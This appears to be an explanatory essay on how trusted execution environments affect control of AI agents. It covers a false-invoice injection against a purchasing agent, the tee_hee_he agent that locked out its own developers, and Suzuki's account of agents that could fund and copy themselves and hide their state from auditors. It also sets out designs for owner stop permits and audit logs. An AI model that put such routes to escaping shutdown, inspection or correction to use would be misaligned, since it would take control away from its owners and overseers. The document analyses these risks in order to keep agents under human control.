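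Even a 2% success rate is worthwhile for an attacker because invoices cost almost nothing to send. If 1,000 companies used such an agent and the attacker sent each one 15 versions of the invoice, about 20 would pay, for a total of €9,600. The success rate on real invoices may differ from the benchmark rate, but the caps enforced by each company's bank would still be the main limit on its loss.

### Reading, changing, stopping and revoking

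After paying the false invoice, the company will want to know what happened inside the agent. On an ordinary host, an investigator could copy the agent's memory and look for the text that misled it. A TEE that keeps thieves from reading that memory also keeps out investigators, auditors and regulators.

"Control of an agent" covers four powers, which a TEE affects differently.

| Power | Who has it on an ordinary host | Who has it with a perfect TEE |
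|---|---|---|
| Reading the agent's memory and keys | the operator | nobody, unless the agent's program provides a way |
| Changing its software or instructions | the operator | whoever the agent's program accepts changes from, or whoever can approve a new version |
| Stopping it | the operator | the operator, for copies on that host |
| Revoking its authority | the owner, the identity provider and the relying parties | the same parties |

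If copies of an agent run at three cloud companies, each company can stop only the copies on its own machines. Revoking the agent's credentials can affect all the copies at once, but it does not stop them from paying with an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet.

### An agent that locked out its developers

In 2024, developers from the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain group Flashbots gave up the power to read or change an agent. The agent, called tee_hee_he, posted on the social network X and had its own wallet on the Ethereum blockchain. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* explains why. If a developer has the password to an AI's account, followers cannot tell who wrote a post, and the developer cannot prove they have forgotten the password.

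The agent's wallet was easier to secure than its X account. The agent's program created the wallet's private key inside an Intel TDX virtual machine and never released it, whereas people already knew the X account's password.

1. The developers gave the program the login for an email account without recovery options. The program replaced the password with one it had generated inside the TEE.
2. The program logged in to X, changed that password too, and attached the email address. It removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all open sessions.
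3. It then requested an attestation report containing the account's name. The published code made this request only after the password change, so the report was evidence that the developers no longer had access.
4. It obtained an OAuth token and used it to post every 30 minutes.

Nobody could log in to the virtual machine, and an administrator could influence it only by switching it off. After seven days, the program printed the account's credentials to a debugging log so that the developers could recover the account.

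The agent was less independent than this suggests. Its language model ran elsewhere, and queries went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them to models. The developers trusted OpenRouter to handle the queries honestly. Anyone who could alter the answers could control what the agent posted. X could presumably suspend the account, and the email provider might have been able to reset the password. The agent also ran on a single machine, so the developers could unplug it.

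### Weights that come from a key

tee_hee_he's proof of identity depended on Intel's hardware. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, uses cryptography instead to tie an agent's model to its key, an approach called *cryptographic individuality*. Suzuki's agent is a tiny neural network with 416 weights, W, which a fixed formula derives from its private key, sk:

W = HKDF(sk, tag)

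HKDF is a standard function for deriving new secrets from an existing one, and the tag is a public label. When the agent registers on a test version of the Solana blockchain, it publishes its public key, a hash of W, and a mathematical proof that both come from the same sk. At every later step, it has to prove that it used weights with that hash, and sign the result. In a test, the blockchain program rejected a step that used different weights. One agent ran this way for 2.36 days.

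Without relying on a chip manufacturer, the method shows which weights the agent used, but it doesn't protect the agent's key. Suzuki states that compromising the host process amounts to compromising the agent, because that process holds the key. An operator can halt the agent by not submitting its steps, or seize it by copying the key. After a theft, the owner can't move the agent's identity to a new key, so they must start again with a new agent.

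The method doesn't suit the purchasing agent's language model either, because the model's weights come from training, not a formula. For such agents, Suzuki suggests tying identity to a signed record of prompts and memory.

### Is it good if nobody can steer the agent?

The main argument for locking out an agent's developers and operator is that nobody can then secretly steer it. Suppose two suppliers send sealed bids to a company's agent, which must choose the lower one. If the agent runs on an ordinary company server, the suppliers have to trust the company's staff not to read the bids early or change the rule. If it runs in a TEE with published code, each supplier can check the rule in advance. Nous Research goes further and calls an agent "just a sophisticated puppet" if it cannot prove exclusive ownership of its accounts.

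The main argument against shutting the host out is that nobody may be able to correct the agent when it goes wrong. If the text of the false invoice stays in the purchasing agent's memory, the agent may keep paying the attacker. At 20 payments a day of €480 each, a seven-day lockout like tee_hee_he's would cost €67,200, unless somebody blocked the card.

Suzuki warns that several plausible improvements could together produce an agent that is very hard to stop. Suzuki's present agent stops if the blockchain fails, its account runs low, the operator stops computing its proofs, or the holder of another key stops signing its input data. An agent that earned money would no longer need its funder, and a committee could replace the single keyholder who signs the input data. Suzuki also suggests that keeping the secret key sk in a trusted execution environment (TEE) or splitting it among machines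 would remove the operator's control, though someone could still switch off a single TEE. If the agent could also derive keys for offspring, it could fund and copy itself, and no single operator could halt it.

Such an agent could also encrypt its internal state so that only the agent process could read it. Suzuki asks whether agents should have internal states that no auditor can inspect.

Nadella's October 2026 essay takes the opposite approach. It argues that companies should assume from the start that an AI model is compromised, and treat it like an insider with access to important systems who can make mistakes or come under somebody else's control. An authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task, which Nadella compares to having an emergency brake. The essay also calls for controls outside the model and for tamper-proof records that people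 can read.

A company can satisfy much of both arguments, because secretly steering an agent mostly requires the power to read or change it, while an emergency brake requires only the power to stop it. The company can openly give one person the brake without giving anyone secret access. That person would still have some influence over the agent, as the repeated restarts showed, so every use of the brake should leave a record.

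The operator's power switch is not enough to meet Nadella's demand. When a company rents a server, the cloud provider controls the switch, but the authorised person works for the company. The provider might refuse to turn the server off, or might not know about a copy of the agent running elsewhere.

### Giving the brake to the owner instead of the host

tee_hee_he's seven-day limit is a simple way to return control to people. A company on a rented server would need to improve it in two respects. The program should encrypt the credentials for the owner before writing them to a log that the host might read, and the waiting period should not depend on the host's clock.

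In a related experiment, described in *TEE-enabled Social Games*, volunteers gave a program in an SGX enclave permission to use their X accounts. The program's code let it post only one message from each account, and it recorded its actions on a public blockchain. The volunteers could withdraw their permission in X's settings or delete the message, and the host could not prevent either.

Neither design lets the owner inspect an agent mid-task or stop one whose host refuses to cooperate. The purchasing agent's program could allow both if it contained the public keys of the owner and an auditor and followed two rules.

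- *Inspection*: before each tool call, the program records what the model read and what it proposed. It encrypts the record for the auditor, sends it to a log server away from the host, and waits for a signed receipt.
- *Stopping*: before every tenth tool call, the program picks a fresh random number and asks the owner to sign a permit containing it. Without the permit, the program makes no more calls.

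The measurement covers this code, so a regulator can use attestation to check that the agent follows both rules. The host can block the receipts and permits, but this only stops the agent, which the host could do anyway. The host cannot keep the agent working after the owner refuses a permit. If the host restores the agent from an earlier state, the program picks a new number after the restart and needs a new permit. The program counts calls instead of minutes, so the host gains nothing by slowing the clock.

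With this rule, a hijacked agent could make as many as ten more payments, worth €5,000 in total, after the owner decides to stop it. Requiring a permit for every payment would reduce this to €500, but the agent couldn't pay anyone while the permit server was down. The company should also revoke the agent's credentials at the card processor, which may stop the payments sooner.

A thief who stole the auditor's key could read every budget and contract in the log, but could not sign payments or change the agent. The company could reduce the risk by splitting the key among the owner, an outside auditor and a regulator, so that two of the three must cooperate to read a record.

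Nadella warns against letting a single model control both its behaviour and the evidence about it, so ordinary code has to write the log. Even a complete log may not explain a decision. Nadella considers it essential for people to see a model's written reasoning, but says this reasoning is not dependable enough on its own.

Suzuki proposes a *vote-to-pause* for blockchain agents, in which a committee could suspend an agent's further steps if enough members voted to do so. If one member out of five can pause the agent, a single hostile member can keep it from working, but if all five must agree, a single bribed member can keep it running.

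Suzuki has not built this mechanism but thinks agents that earn money and reproduce must have it. It would have to be in such an agent's blockchain program from the start. On 2 August 2026, Suzuki permanently gave up the power to change the programs that govern the existing agents, so nobody can add a pause to them now.
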